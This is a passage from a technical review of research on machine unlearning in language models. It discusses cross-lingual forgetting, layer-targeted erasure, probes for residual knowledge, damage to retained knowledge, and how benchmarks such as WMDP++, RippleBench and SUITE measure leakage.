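However, the percentages are upper limits because the researchers adjusted the strength of the shift on the same questions they used to measure recovery. The shift may also have made the model more willing to guess, although guessing is unlikely to explain a recovery of 90%. Running the same experiment on a reference model trained to refuse would show how much guessing adds to the measured recovery.

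### Shared and language-specific components

If all languages share one representation of a fact, removing that representation should make the model forget the fact in every language. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tested this on the model's weights instead of its internal states. Their method, UNLEARN, trains a compact set of weight changes that represents the facts in one language. They trained a set for each of five languages, plus Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters, and looked for what the sets had in common.

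To separate two sets, the method removes from each direction v in one set the part that points along a direction u in the other:

v′ = v − ((v·u)/(u·u)) u

This leaves a component that all the languages share and a smaller one specific to each language. When Lizzo and Heck removed the shared component, the model passed TOFU's forgetting test in every language and kept most of its general ability. When they removed the component specific to one language, the model passed the test in that language and hardly changed in the others.

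Removing the shared component unsurprisingly affected every language, since the researchers had defined it as what the languages have in common. The more informative result is that a model can lose access to a fact in Hindi because of a change that affects only Hindi. A test in Hindi alone would not distinguish this from losing the fact altogether. The experiments used only UNLEARN, so they don't show which component other methods change.

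In a second paper, Lizzo and Heck use these components to explain why forgetting differs between English and Hindi. The table gives p-values from TOFU's test, where a value above 0.1 is a pass.

| Unlearned in | Tested in | Llama 3 | Aya 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0.257 | 0.315 |
| English | Hindi in Latin letters | 0.174 | 0.149 |
| English | Hindi | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Hindi | Hindi | 0.154 | 0.194 |
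| Hindi | Hindi in Latin letters | 0.090 | 0.156 |
| Hindi | English | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | English | 0.112 | 0.134 |

Unlearning in English narrowly failed to carry over to Hindi, and unlearning in Hindi failed more clearly to carry over to English. According to the researchers, unlearning in one language can leave another language's own component in place. This explains why forgetting carries over only in part, but not why the direction matters. Lizzo and Heck suggest that English has more influence on the models because their training data contained more of it. The script clearly matters too, since unlearning in Hindi did carry over to English when the Hindi was written in Latin letters.

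A failed test doesn't prove the model still has the knowledge, because the test detects any difference from the reference model, including damage. After unlearning in English, Llama 3's general ability score in Hindi fell from 0.41 to 0.28, so damage may explain some of the failure there. In an extreme case, gradient ascent reduced Llama 3's score in English to zero, and the model still failed the test with a p-value of about 10⁻²².

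### Unlearning in the middle layers

In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) tried to use the representation that languages share. They looked for layers where a question and its translation produce similar states, and where states don't group by language. In Llama-3.1-8B, these were layers 8 to 23. They then applied unlearning by changing the weights of only one layer in that range.

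The researchers used school chemistry questions as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and history and law questions for the knowledge the model should keep. They trained the model on all these questions in seven languages, then applied RMU in English, Spanish and Portuguese and tested the model in all seven. The table gives average accuracy.

| Layer changed | Chemistry | History and law |
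|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 59% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 21.9% |
| 9 | 1.3% | 54.7% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 57.3% |
| 30 | 74.0% | 59.1% |

Changing layer 30 had almost no effect on the model's chemistry answers. Changing layer 2 removed them but ruined the model's performance in the languages that the researchers had not used for unlearning. In German, accuracy on history and law fell from 58% to 1%. Changing the middle layers removed the chemistry answers in all seven languages without ruining the model's other knowledge. The result was nearly the same when the researchers unlearned in German, French and Italian instead.

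Gradient ascent on all layers produced the same asymmetry that Lizzo and Heck found. Unlearning in English lowered accuracy on the Hindi chemistry questions from 64% to 48%, while unlearning in Hindi did not change accuracy in any other language.

The case for changing the middle layers is weaker in some of their other experiments. With SimNPO, changing an early layer worked almost as well as changing layer 9. Accuracy after changing the early layer was 0.7% on chemistry and 55.3% on history and law, compared with 0.0% and 58.6% for layer 9. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the selection rule chose layer 19, where average chemistry accuracy was still 15.8% after unlearning. Changing layer 12, which the rule had excluded, reduced it to 1.6%, with only slightly lower accuracy on history and law (11.7%, compared with 13.3% for layer 19).

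Li and colleagues used the logit lens to look for the right answers in Llama's intermediate layers and concluded that the knowledge was really gone. On English chemistry questions, the average probability of the right answer was 29.4% before unlearning and 1.5% after a change to layer 9. Before they taught the model the questions, it had been 23.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had only lost the knowledge should have returned to about 23%.

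The most likely reason for the much lower figure is that the model no longer gave sensible answers to anything that looked like a chemistry question. The logit lens can miss information that remains in scrambled form, because it applies a fixed conversion to the internal states that RMU is designed to scramble. A model could also score below chance by avoiding the right answer, but only if it still contained the information needed to identify it.

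The method's design is another reason for doubt. The researchers adjusted weights in every layer when they taught the model the chemistry questions, but unlearning changed only one layer, so whatever the other 31 had learned was still in their weights. The model may have been unable to use that knowledge, but this is suppression by the definition used here, and it could be reversible.

### Measuring leftover information in bits

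Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, used linear probes to measure what remains in a model after unlearning. The probes predict whether a text belonged to the forget set and don't extract the forgotten fact itself. If a probe can still distinguish forget-set texts from others, the model has kept some trace of them.

The researchers measure the trace in bits. If half of the texts belong to the forget set, a perfect probe has one bit of information about each text and a probe that guesses has none. A probe that is wrong 14% of the time has about 0.4 bits. They then divide the information in the original model's states into a part that unlearning removed and a part that the unlearned model still shares:

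information in the original = removed + shared

They call the shared part residual knowledge. To estimate it, they train one probe on each model's final layer and require the two probes to make the same predictions. The table gives their results, in bits, for TOFU on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Removed | Shared | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
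| GradDiff | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

For a reference model, which served as a control, the shared part was only 0.002 bits, so the probes weren't just picking up differences in subject or style between the two groups of texts. The results for Gemma and Qwen were similar.

By the researchers' equation, however, each sum should equal the information in the original model and therefore be the same for every method. The sums actually range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, so some of these figures must be substantially wrong.

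The shared part may also measure something other than leftover knowledge. A probe may pick out a text in the original model because the model learned it, and in the unlearned model because unlearning changed the internal states that the text produces. The two probes would then agree, and the measure would count this as leftover knowledge. The reference model can't rule this out, since it never went through unlearning. But RMU is designed to shift the states of forget texts and still got the lowest score, which suggests that such changes aren't the main cause of the agreement.

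Goel and colleagues tested whether their measure predicts how easily forgotten knowledge can be recovered. They used two known recovery procedures, one of which retrains the model on a few harmless examples. Both recovered more from models that the measure rated as having more residual knowledge, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 for retraining and 0.45 to 0.56 for the other procedure. A standard test of whether a model has seen a text predicted recovery less well in every case, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.51. The measure is therefore useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, but it leaves at least half of the variation in recovery unexplained.

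This audit is a poor guide to whether knowledge will resurface in other contexts. RMU did best in the audit and GradDiff second worst, but RMU left far more knowledge accessible than GradDiff in Skow and colleagues' tests in other languages, and it leaked every fact in Peleg and colleagues' tests with reversed questions. The order of the methods is nearly the opposite in those tests, although the three studies used different models, and the audit and Skow's tests used different facts from Peleg's.

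Researchers can also apply the probes to single questions, which can reveal differences that an average over all authors would hide. For a question about a popular book by one forgotten author, the estimated probability that the text was in the forget set fell from 0.95 in the original model to 0.17 after unlearning. For a question about another author's writing style, it fell only from 0.92 to 0.85.

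### What a probe can prove

A probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas's probes still picked out right answers when the model's own answers were no better than guesses. The knowledge may have been there but suppressed, or the probe may have combined pieces of information in a way the model never does. Because a probe learns from labelled examples, some of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from the model's knowledge. One way to check is to retrain the probe with the labels shuffled. If it still does well on its training examples, it can memorise them, and only its results on new examples count as evidence.

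A better control is to train the same kind of probe on a reference model. Lynch and colleagues had no such model for Harry Potter, so some of what their probes detected may have been general knowledge. Goel and colleagues could make this comparison, which makes their finding of a leftover trace more convincing, even though the trace isn't the fact itself.

A probe that finds nothing proves even less, because it may be too simple. Suppose a model represents "true" by giving two numbers in its state the same sign, and "false" by giving them opposite signs. A linear probe can't detect this, since no weighted sum of the two numbers separates the cases. Goel and colleagues therefore describe their estimate as a lower bound, so a high figure is a reason to reject a model, but a low one is not a reason to trust it.

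Probes, too, are partly limited to testing one route at a time. A model's internal states depend on the text it is processing, so probing them with English questions reveals little about what a Hindi question or a computer program would activate. Goel and colleagues tested only English.

Xiang and colleagues changed the model's internal states. If the model gives the forgotten answer after such a change, it can use the information, which reading the states alone can't establish. If it doesn't give the answer, the result is still inconclusive, because a different change might have worked.

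Retraining gives a different kind of evidence because it changes the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024) found that retraining an unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts can bring back others that were not in the retraining data. If the facts are independent, the model can't have inferred the missing ones from the retraining data, so it must have kept some information about them. Retraining could also just make the model more willing to answer, or better at guessing in the test's format. Researchers can check for this by retraining a reference model on the same facts and seeing how many of the others it gets right.

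## Which related knowledge should survive?

Suppose someone asks an unlearned model when the space shuttle Challenger first flew, and it correctly answers 1983. This answer is a leak if the developers wanted the model to forget the shuttle altogether, but if they wanted it to forget only the Challenger disaster, the model should still be able to give it. This has to be decided before testing in distant contexts, because a story or a program about the shuttle will mix facts the model should have lost with facts it should have kept.

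The question about the first flight comes from SUITE, in which Peleg and colleagues sort the knowledge around each forgotten subject into 16 tiers by how closely related it is. The closest tier covers other facts about the shuttle. When they unlearned the disaster using only direct questions, accuracy on that tier fell from 44% to 16% with NPO and to zero with GradDiff and RMU. GradDiff also lowered accuracy from 36% to 6% on questions that only looked like the forgotten ones, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. The earlier benchmark that Peleg and colleagues imitated measures retention on the training questions themselves, and by that measure GradDiff's score rose from 28% to 45%.

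*From Domains to Instances* (2026) distinguishes requests to forget a whole domain, such as Harry Potter, from requests to forget particular items. In both cases, it extends the ideal forget set to every rewording that carries the same information. This covers paraphrases, but the developer still has to decide whether a related fact, such as the shuttle's first flight, belongs to the domain being forgotten.

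### What a reference model would keep

Under the strict definition of unlearning, a model should keep whatever a reference model would know. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard to explain why blocking answers often goes wrong. The forget set and the retain set may support the same answer. A method can block too few wordings, so that the model still leaks the fact in a paraphrase, or so many that it also removes answers the retained texts support.

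Unlearning can block answers that a model would give from the retained texts alone, and the resulting error has a minimum size. Let ρ be the probability that the reference model gives to the blocked answers, and α the highest probability that the unlearned model may give them. If α is smaller than ρ, the two models must differ by at least ρ − α. For example, if a model trained only on the retained texts would give an answer 30% of the time, and unlearning pushes that below 5%, the unlearned model differs from the reference model by at least 25 percentage points on that question.

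The reference model isn't the right standard for every purpose, though. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish removing data, which privacy requests call for, from removing everything a model could learn from that data, which copyright holders and developers worried about weapons may want. Even a reference model may have such knowledge, because it can learn the same things from other documents.

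### Surviving knowledge as a failure

Jia and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and on fan fiction based on them, then used the unlearning method NPO to make it forget one of the novels. They then ran a common test of whether a model was trained on a text, using the fan fiction. Sentences appeared less forgotten when the model's internal states for them were less similar to its states for the novel's sentences. The researchers see this as a flaw in the test, since the fan fiction builds on the novel. But they had also trained the model on the fan fiction directly and had not included it in the forget set, so a reference model trained without the novel would still have been trained on the fan fiction.

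They then built a method for generating similar test sentences automatically:

1. They train a copy of the original model on the forget set, to find out which other sentences this makes more likely.
2. They have the model continue a sentence from the forget set, then rephrase the result repeatedly. The procedure favours words that the trained copy prefers, and moves the sentence's internal states away from those of the forget set.
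3. They keep the sentence if it is fluent, if training on the forget set made it clearly more likely, and if its internal states are far enough from those of the 100 most similar forget sentences.

This produces a substitute test set of about 100 sentences, which should draw on the forget set without resembling it. Jia and colleagues compared the two sets on 18 unlearned models, using seven measures of forgetting. The forget sets were the novel, a collection of toxic comments and WMDP's biology texts. In 77 of the 126 comparisons (61%), the average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation. The substitute set looked less forgotten in 68 of these and more forgotten in the other nine. These differences were most common for the novel, at 38 of 42 comparisons, against 22 for biology and 17 for the toxic comments.

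These results show that a model that scores well on the forget set may not do so on related text. They are weaker evidence that the models kept knowledge specific to the novel. Extra training on one fantasy novel probably makes fantasy prose in general more likely, and the retain set consisted of 11 other fantasy novels. The researchers partly answer this objection by grouping sentences from all the novels by topic, and 90% of the substitute sentences fell into groups dominated by the forgotten novel. But when they used only the forgotten novel's topics, 63% fitted none of them.

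### Lost knowledge as a failure

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) examines whether unlearning also removes knowledge that should survive. It defines a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set doesn't contain the answer.

To find gaps in knowledge close to the forgotten subject, an AI model writes harmless questions about keywords from the harmful texts. A text about mixing dangerous chemicals might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. To find gaps in less related subjects, another model is trained to write questions that the unlearned model can't answer. The question-writing model earns the highest reward when a valid question makes the unlearned model produce gibberish, and extra reward for variety. A filter then removes invalid questions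 and any that could be answered from the forget set.

An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the percentage of answers that scored 1 after unlearning, along with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Method | Questions from keywords | Questions from the search | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5 | 89.4 | 53.5 | 51.2 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for other changes | 75.2 | 89.4 | 53.5 | 51.6 |
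| NPO with retain training | 31.7 | 82.3 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| RMU | 45.7 | 98.7 | 58.5 | 57.4 |

Before unlearning, none of the answers to the keyword questions got the lowest score, and at most 1% of the answers to the other questions did. After unlearning, the RMU model could no longer coherently answer some questions, such as how virology relates to medicine and molecular biology. MMLU scores barely reflected the damage.

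The 98.7% figure comes from 75 questions that the search selected because the RMU model failed on them, so it doesn't mean that the model fails on nearly every harmless question. The keyword figures are better evidence of how common the damage is near the forgotten subject, because the researchers wrote those questions without using the unlearned models.

Ko and colleagues had difficulty repairing these gaps. When they retrained the LLMU model on the questions they had found, its answers improved, but the share of harmful answers rose from zero to 10% with one form of retraining and 90% with another. They also tried adding the questions to the retain set and unlearning again from the original model. This kept harmful answers at zero, but after three rounds a new search still found questions for which 92% of the model's answers got the lowest score. They argue that researchers should predict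 which knowledge is at risk before unlearning. *PreUnlearn* (2026) attempts this by comparing forget sets with the evaluation material.

### How the purpose changes the verdict

A model that has unlearned papers about dangerous viruses may still be able to explain how viruses evolve. Jia and colleagues would expect successful unlearning to make that explanation less likely if training on the papers makes it more likely. Ko and colleagues would count the loss of the explanation as damage if the papers don't contain it.

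The two groups disagree least about privacy. Jia and colleagues say that their substitute sets aren't needed when the aim is to remove personal information, and removing a patient's record from a model should leave its general knowledge of the disease intact. For copyright, which knowledge should survive depends on the request. A publisher might object to a model that writes new stories about its characters but have no claim against one that discusses the plot.

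The conflict is greatest for hazardous knowledge. Ko and colleagues want to preserve everything harmless, but ordinary virology can help someone work out an unlearned fact. Removing that virology would make the model safer but less useful to doctors and students. Tests can measure both effects, but how to weigh them is a value judgment.

### Hazardous questions and their safe neighbours

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) measures both effects on the same models. Its benchmark, WMDP++, adds two tests to WMDP's direct questions. The first tries several known ways of drawing out suppressed answers by adding text to the prompt, and its score is the highest accuracy any of them achieves. The second consists of safe questions close to the hazardous ones. The researchers had GPT-5.2 identify 25 topics in WMDP's biology questions and write four harmless expert-level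 questions on each, then did the same for cybersecurity.

They tested RMU, NPO, SimNPO, ELM and OrthoGrad. ELM trains a model to write about the subject as a novice would, and OrthoGrad restricts the unlearning updates to directions that should leave a small retain set unaffected. The table gives percentage accuracy in biology, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model and method | Direct questions | Hardest elicitation | Safe neighbouring questions | School and college biology | MMLU |
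|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1 | – | 100 | 74.7 | 60.1 |
| Llama, RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 26 | 37.9 | 40.2 |
| Llama, ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 48 | 66.3 | 53.9 |
| Llama, NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 36 | 54.2 | 49.0 |
| Llama, SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 29 | 41.9 | 37.1 |
| Llama, OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 38 | 62.1 | 53.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9 | – | 98 | 72.0 | 58.7 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 47 | 69.2 | 57.6 |
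| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6 | 54.1 | 28 | 46.3 | 52.8 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 26 | 37.4 | 42.3 |
| Zephyr, SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 67 | 60.1 | 47.4 |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 36 | 57.7 | 52.7 |

On Llama, RMU and SimNPO score almost the same on direct questions, at 25% and 26%. Under the hardest elicitation, RMU rises only to 28%, while SimNPO reaches 60%. After correcting for guesses, the SimNPO model could still give about 80% of the hazardous answers that the original model could. Diamant and colleagues conclude that RMU's forgetting is much more robust.

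### Precise forgetting or broad damage?

The other columns show that the Llama model with RMU also dropped from 100% to 26% on the safe neighbouring questions, and that its score on school and college biology fell by half. On MMLU, which mostly covers other subjects, it lost more than half of its accuracy above guessing. A model this damaged would leak little whether or not it had specifically lost the hazardous knowledge.

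In cybersecurity, Llama with RMU scored 26.6% on hazardous questions, both when asked directly and under the hardest elicitation. This was the lowest leakage of any method on that model. But the model scored 25% on safe neighbouring questions and 23% on MMLU, so it could no longer answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. NPO preserved the most safe cybersecurity knowledge on Llama, with 77% on the neighbouring questions, but its accuracy on hazardous questions rose to 41.7% under the hardest elicitation, close to the original model's 44.4%.

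Damage to safe knowledge doesn't guarantee low leakage either. Llama scored only 29% on the safe biology questions after SimNPO, about the same as after RMU, yet most of the hazardous knowledge remained accessible. The safe knowledge may also have been suppressed rather than erased. For ELM on Zephyr, accuracy on the safe questions rose from 28% to 93% when other solved safe questions came first, which is direct evidence of suppression. Diamant and colleagues didn't apply the hardest elicitation to the safe questions, so it is unclear how much of the other models' safe knowledge would have come back.

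RMU was more selective on Zephyr, where it hardly affected MMLU or school biology. But accuracy on the safe neighbouring questions fell from 98% to 47%. After subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing, the model kept 30% of its original accuracy on these questions and 16% on the hazardous ones, which rose to 28% under the hardest elicitation. RMU therefore separated biology from other subjects quite well, but was rather poor at separating hazardous biology from the safe topics close to it.

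The difference between Llama and Zephyr may come from tuning. For RMU on Zephyr, the researchers used a model released by the method's developers, but they chose the settings for Llama themselves. RMU did well under elicitation, but it failed on SUITE's reversed questions, which drew out every fact.

There are only 100 safe questions in each subject, so differences of a few points mean little. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only AI models checked the biology ones. Llama's perfect score before unlearning is surprising for questions meant to be at PhD level, and may mean the wording gave some answers away. None of these limitations is likely to explain a fall from 100% to 26%.

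### Harmless questions in hazardous company

A model can also fail on a harmless question because of the text around it. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a model unlearned with RMU that scored 56.4% on MMLU. Its accuracy fell to 29.4% when they placed a hazardous WMDP question before each MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. In another example, the model correctly said that chlorophyll makes plants green, but after a preface containing words such as "biosecurity", it answered the same question with "This is a saaaa".

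Ling and colleagues argue that the later layers can't process internal states that RMU has pushed in a random direction. Their own method steers the states for text to be forgotten towards nearby states from retained text. Its MMLU score was almost the same as RMU's, at 56.6%, and fell to 43.0% when a hazardous question came first, which is a smaller loss than RMU's but still a large one. A wrong answer in a test that uses a long story or conversation could therefore come from this disruption and not from forgetting.

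### How losses change with distance

Diamant and colleagues divide questions into a few groups, but relatedness is a matter of degree. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) built *RippleBench* to measure how much knowledge a model loses at each distance from the unlearned subject. They had an AI model identify 584 topics in WMDP's biology questions, found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles most similar to each topic, and generated 352,961 questions from those articles. For influenza B, the closest articles cover other flu viruses. Rhinovirus comes later, then herd immunity. Articles past about the 500th are unrelated to flu; one is about a cyberattack on the British Library.

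The loss at distance x is the average drop in accuracy after unlearning, taken over all topics at that distance. All eight methods tested on Llama-3-8B caused the largest loss near the forgotten subject and smaller losses further away. ELM's losses shrank smoothly with distance, while GradDiff caused large losses at every distance. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also found larger losses for retained examples whose internal states were closer to those of the forget set.

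Rinberg and colleagues found much higher accuracy on the closest Wikipedia questions than on WMDP's own questions. They suggest that the methods suppressed particular wordings but left the underlying concepts intact. That may be so, but many of the Wikipedia questions ask about harmless facts that a model should keep. Some of the gap could also come from the distribution of correct answers, since C was correct in 44% of the generated questions. A model that had broken down and always chose C would score 44% on them instead of the usual 25%.

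The researchers also report that the pattern of losses depends on the method and hardly on the model. The evidence is strongest for ELM, which gave nearly identical curves on four model families. For RMU, the claim is harder to reconcile with Diamant and colleagues' results, in which the damage was far greater on Llama than on Zephyr. Differences in training time may partly explain this discrepancy. In RippleBench, RMU's accuracy kept falling as unlearning continued, while ELM's dropped early and then partly recovered. The same method can therefore cause quite different losses depending on its settings and when unlearning stops.

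Removing knowledge learned in pretraining may unavoidably remove some other knowledge too. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, proves this under certain assumptions. If experimenters taught the model the facts themselves, they can go back to the version from before that training and lose nothing else. No such version exists for pretrained knowledge, and the proof shows that some other knowledge must be lost. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which first teach the model the facts it will be made to forget, may therefore make precise forgetting look easier than it is for real subjects.

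Better training data can still reduce the damage. SUITE's full training data reduced leaks for both GradDiff and NPO, but improved retention only for GradDiff, whose average accuracy on knowledge to be kept rose from 24% to 45%, compared with 51% in the original model. The closest tier remained the hardest to protect. After Llama had unlearned all four of SUITE's subjects in turn, accuracy on that tier fell from 44% to 17% with GradDiff and to 39% with JensUn++, the most successful method.

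## How can a test cover distant contexts?

Developers can't check for unlearned knowledge in every language, story and program, so every test covers only a sample of contexts. The meaning of a pass depends on how they chose that sample.

Lizzo and Heck divide tests into three increasingly demanding levels. The table's last column gives the strongest conclusion that passing each level can support.

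| Level | What the tester tries | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | The benchmark's own questions in their usual form | The model no longer answers these questions |
| Changes of route | The same questions in other words, languages, scripts or media | The forgetting holds on the routes tested |
| Deliberate recovery | Prompts designed to extract the fact, or retraining | The recovery methods tried did not bring the fact back |

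Most benchmarks use only their original questions. Lizzo and Heck accept that even passing all three levels can't certify deletion. They ask researchers to choose routes that fit their claim and to report which ones they tested. For example, a company that publishes its model's weights has to expect others to retrain it, which is less of a concern for a company that offers only a chat service.

Requests for stories and programs don't fit neatly into this scheme. The middle level covers changes that preserve the meaning of a question, but a request for a bedtime story about Harry Potter and his friends gives the model a different task. It also isn't a deliberate attempt to recover the unlearned knowledge.

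### Choosing and checking the questions

To find out whether forgetting spreads to a new context, researchers have to keep that context out of the unlearning data. Peleg and colleagues used SUITE's indirect questions only for testing, along with the five most distant of their 16 tiers of knowledge the model should keep. In one set-up, Lizzo and Heck unlearned facts in several languages together and tested the model in a language they had left out.

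Even one kind of distance can produce too many contexts to test. With 174 combinations of language and script, Skow and colleagues could have paired questions and answers in 30,276 ways for each model. They scored only the pairings where the question or the answer was in the trained language or English, or where both were in the same language, which came to fewer than 900. We can therefore learn little from their results about a question in Thai with an answer in Swahili.

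They also reworded questions in 25 ways. In all three model families, changing the modal verbs (words such as "can" and "should") left the correct answer most accessible after unlearning. Small changes in wording also affected how likely a model was to give the correct answer. One unlearned model gave it a likelihood of 0.62 when asked "What is the full name of the author" born in Baku on a certain date, and 0.83 when the request began with "Tell me".

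Researchers also need to leave out routes that failed to elicit the fact from the original model, as Skow and colleagues did. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, used a simpler filter, trying to recover only answers that the original model had got right. But a filter based on a single answer keeps some questions that the original model got right by chance. If the unlearned model gets those wrong, the difference looks like forgetting.

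Translations need a separate check. Bilingual reviewers passed 93% to 99% of Lizzo and Heck's TOFU translations after checking that each one preserved the author's identity, the facts, the correct answer and the overall meaning. Translations into the four languages in their usual scripts scored 0.86 to 0.89 on an automatic quality measure. Lizzo and Heck report no such score for Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters, which had the lowest human pass rates. A few bad translations distort the results less when researchers also test a reference model, because both models get the same faulty questions.

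### Generating questions automatically

People can write and check only so many questions. MUSE, a benchmark based on news articles and the Harry Potter books, uses 100 questions to test whether a model has forgotten a large collection of text. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning*, built a system called HANKER to generate many more. It works in three steps:

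1. A program extracts facts from the forget set and the retain set, each in the form of two names and a relation, such as "Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School".
2. It deletes any fact that appears in both sets, because the model should keep it.
3. A language model writes about four questions on each remaining fact, using the passage it came from.

For the news articles, this left 16,912 of 24,763 facts and produced 69,609 questions. For the books, it produced 111,855 questions. Skipping the second step, and so including the shared facts, raised the measured memory of the forget set from 19.7% to 26.1% by word overlap.

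The larger test sometimes produced very different results. On the news articles, Jiang and colleagues tested gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other output. They used a second language model to judge whether each answer implied the correct one. Correct answers to MUSE's questions fell from 19 to 3, which looks like nearly complete forgetting, but correct answers to HANKER's questions fell by only 8%, from 23,605 to 21,650.

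The small test also gave contradictory results for the books. After NPO with retain training, no answer to MUSE's questions contained all the words of the correct answer, but the language model judged 34 correct, up from 15 before unlearning. On HANKER's questions, both measures fell, by 70% and 53%.

A larger set of questions can still contain errors. In a manual check, only 76% of the extracted news facts and 61% of the book facts were accurate. The questions were more reliable, with answers that matched the text in 91% of cases for news and 84% for books, perhaps because the model that wrote them could also see the original passage. The news comparison also has no reference model, so some of the 21,650 correct answers may be guesses.

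### Diagnosing knowledge by component

A model can lose some skills in a subject such as cybersecurity while keeping others. Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, tested for this partial loss with cognitive diagnosis, a method educators use to infer which parts of a subject a pupil has mastered. They treated each saved version of a model as a pupil and gave it about 34,000 questions on 13 areas of cyberattack knowledge. Each easier question tested one technique, and the harder ones tested an average of 2.1.

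One of their diagnostic models estimates the probability that pupil i answers question j correctly as

ŷ = σ(f((θᵢ − βⱼ) ⊙ Qⱼ))

Here θᵢ lists the pupil's mastery of each component, and βⱼ lists how much of each the question demands. Qⱼ contains a 1 for every component the question tests and a 0 for the rest, so multiplying by it removes the others. The function f combines the remaining values into one number, which σ turns into a probability. The researchers adjust θ and β until the predictions fit the recorded answers, then read the mastery of each component from θ.

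An overall score can hide differences between areas of knowledge. GradDiff reduced Llama-3-8B's overall accuracy from 62.0% to 16.8%, but the diagnosis showed that the model was still proficient in one of the 13 areas. Two other methods left the model with overall accuracies close to each other, 56.3% and 57.4%, but one had mainly weakened a single area while the other had weakened several.

The method is useful for this breakdown. When Lang and colleagues averaged mastery over all components, the average correlated at 0.93 with plain accuracy, so it added little as an overall score. But for questions that test only one component, plain accuracy in each area would probably give a similar breakdown. GradDiff's accuracy of 16.8% is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model may often have failed to give a valid answer, which makes its remaining knowledge harder to estimate.

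### Borrowing from software testing

Software engineers face a similar problem, since they can't run a program on every possible input. In *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning*, Mazhar and Galhotra (2026) argue that unlearning tests should have four properties that matter in software testing: they should cover indirect influences, show where a leak comes from, require few enough resources to repeat after each batch of deletions, and work without access to the model's internals. They acknowledge that working without this access can make leaks harder to find and trace.

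One proposed method, causal fuzzing, is named after fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program many altered inputs to expose faults. The tester starts with a diagram of what influences what, changes the item that the model should have forgotten, and works out how the change would affect everything that depends on that item. They then compare the model's predictions before and after the change and rank the routes through the diagram by their effect on the predictions.

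Mazhar and Galhotra tried causal fuzzing on tables of data about income, drug use and heart disease. In the heart disease data, they removed the column on smoking and retrained the model. By two standard measures, smoking then seemed to have a negligible influence on the predictions, but causal fuzzing detected a substantial influence through blood pressure and body mass index. In the drug data, education seemed unimportant overall because it had two strong effects in opposite directions. In the income data, age had a moderate influence overall but a dominant one among people under 40.

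These examples show that an average can hide a strong effect, but they are weaker evidence that unlearning failed. Retraining without the smoking column produces a model very close to a reference model, so the remaining influence comes from data that was not removed. Whether that influence counts as a leak is the same dispute as whether a model should be allowed to deduce a forgotten fact from facts it retains.

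The experiments also didn't involve language models. In a table, the tester can change someone's blood pressure without changing the other values. Mazhar and Galhotra say it is still unclear what in a text would correspond to a value like blood pressure, or how to change it without changing what the prompt asks for.

### Asking the same question many times

Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. Most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, so it gives only one answer. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, argued that greedy decoding can miss leaks, and calculated how much a sample of answers can establish about leakage.

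Suppose each answer has a probability p of leaking the fact, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no leak in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a tester sees no leak in 50 answers, the highest leak rate still compatible with this at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

The tester would need 299 answers without a leak to rule out a rate above 1%. Even a low rate matters when many people use a model. If 2% of answers leak, the chance of at least one leak in 100 answers is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The same model would have a 36% chance of producing no leaks in the 50-answer test.

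Scholten and colleagues also give a bound for partial leaks, where each answer gets a score between 0 and 1. The tester takes the share of answers that score above a chosen threshold and adds √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), where n is the number of answers and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The added term is 17 percentage points with 50 answers and about 4 with 1,024, so the bound is informative only with a large sample.

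They applied the first kind of bound to the Harry Potter model from *Who's Harry Potter?*. Under greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten the answers to their questions. But when they sampled its answers, the upper limit on the leak rate was above 10% for 38% of the questions. In another test, they sampled 1,024 answers to a single TOFU question. Pairs of unlearning methods with the same greedy score produced very different ranges of answers.

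### How much of the leakage is luck?

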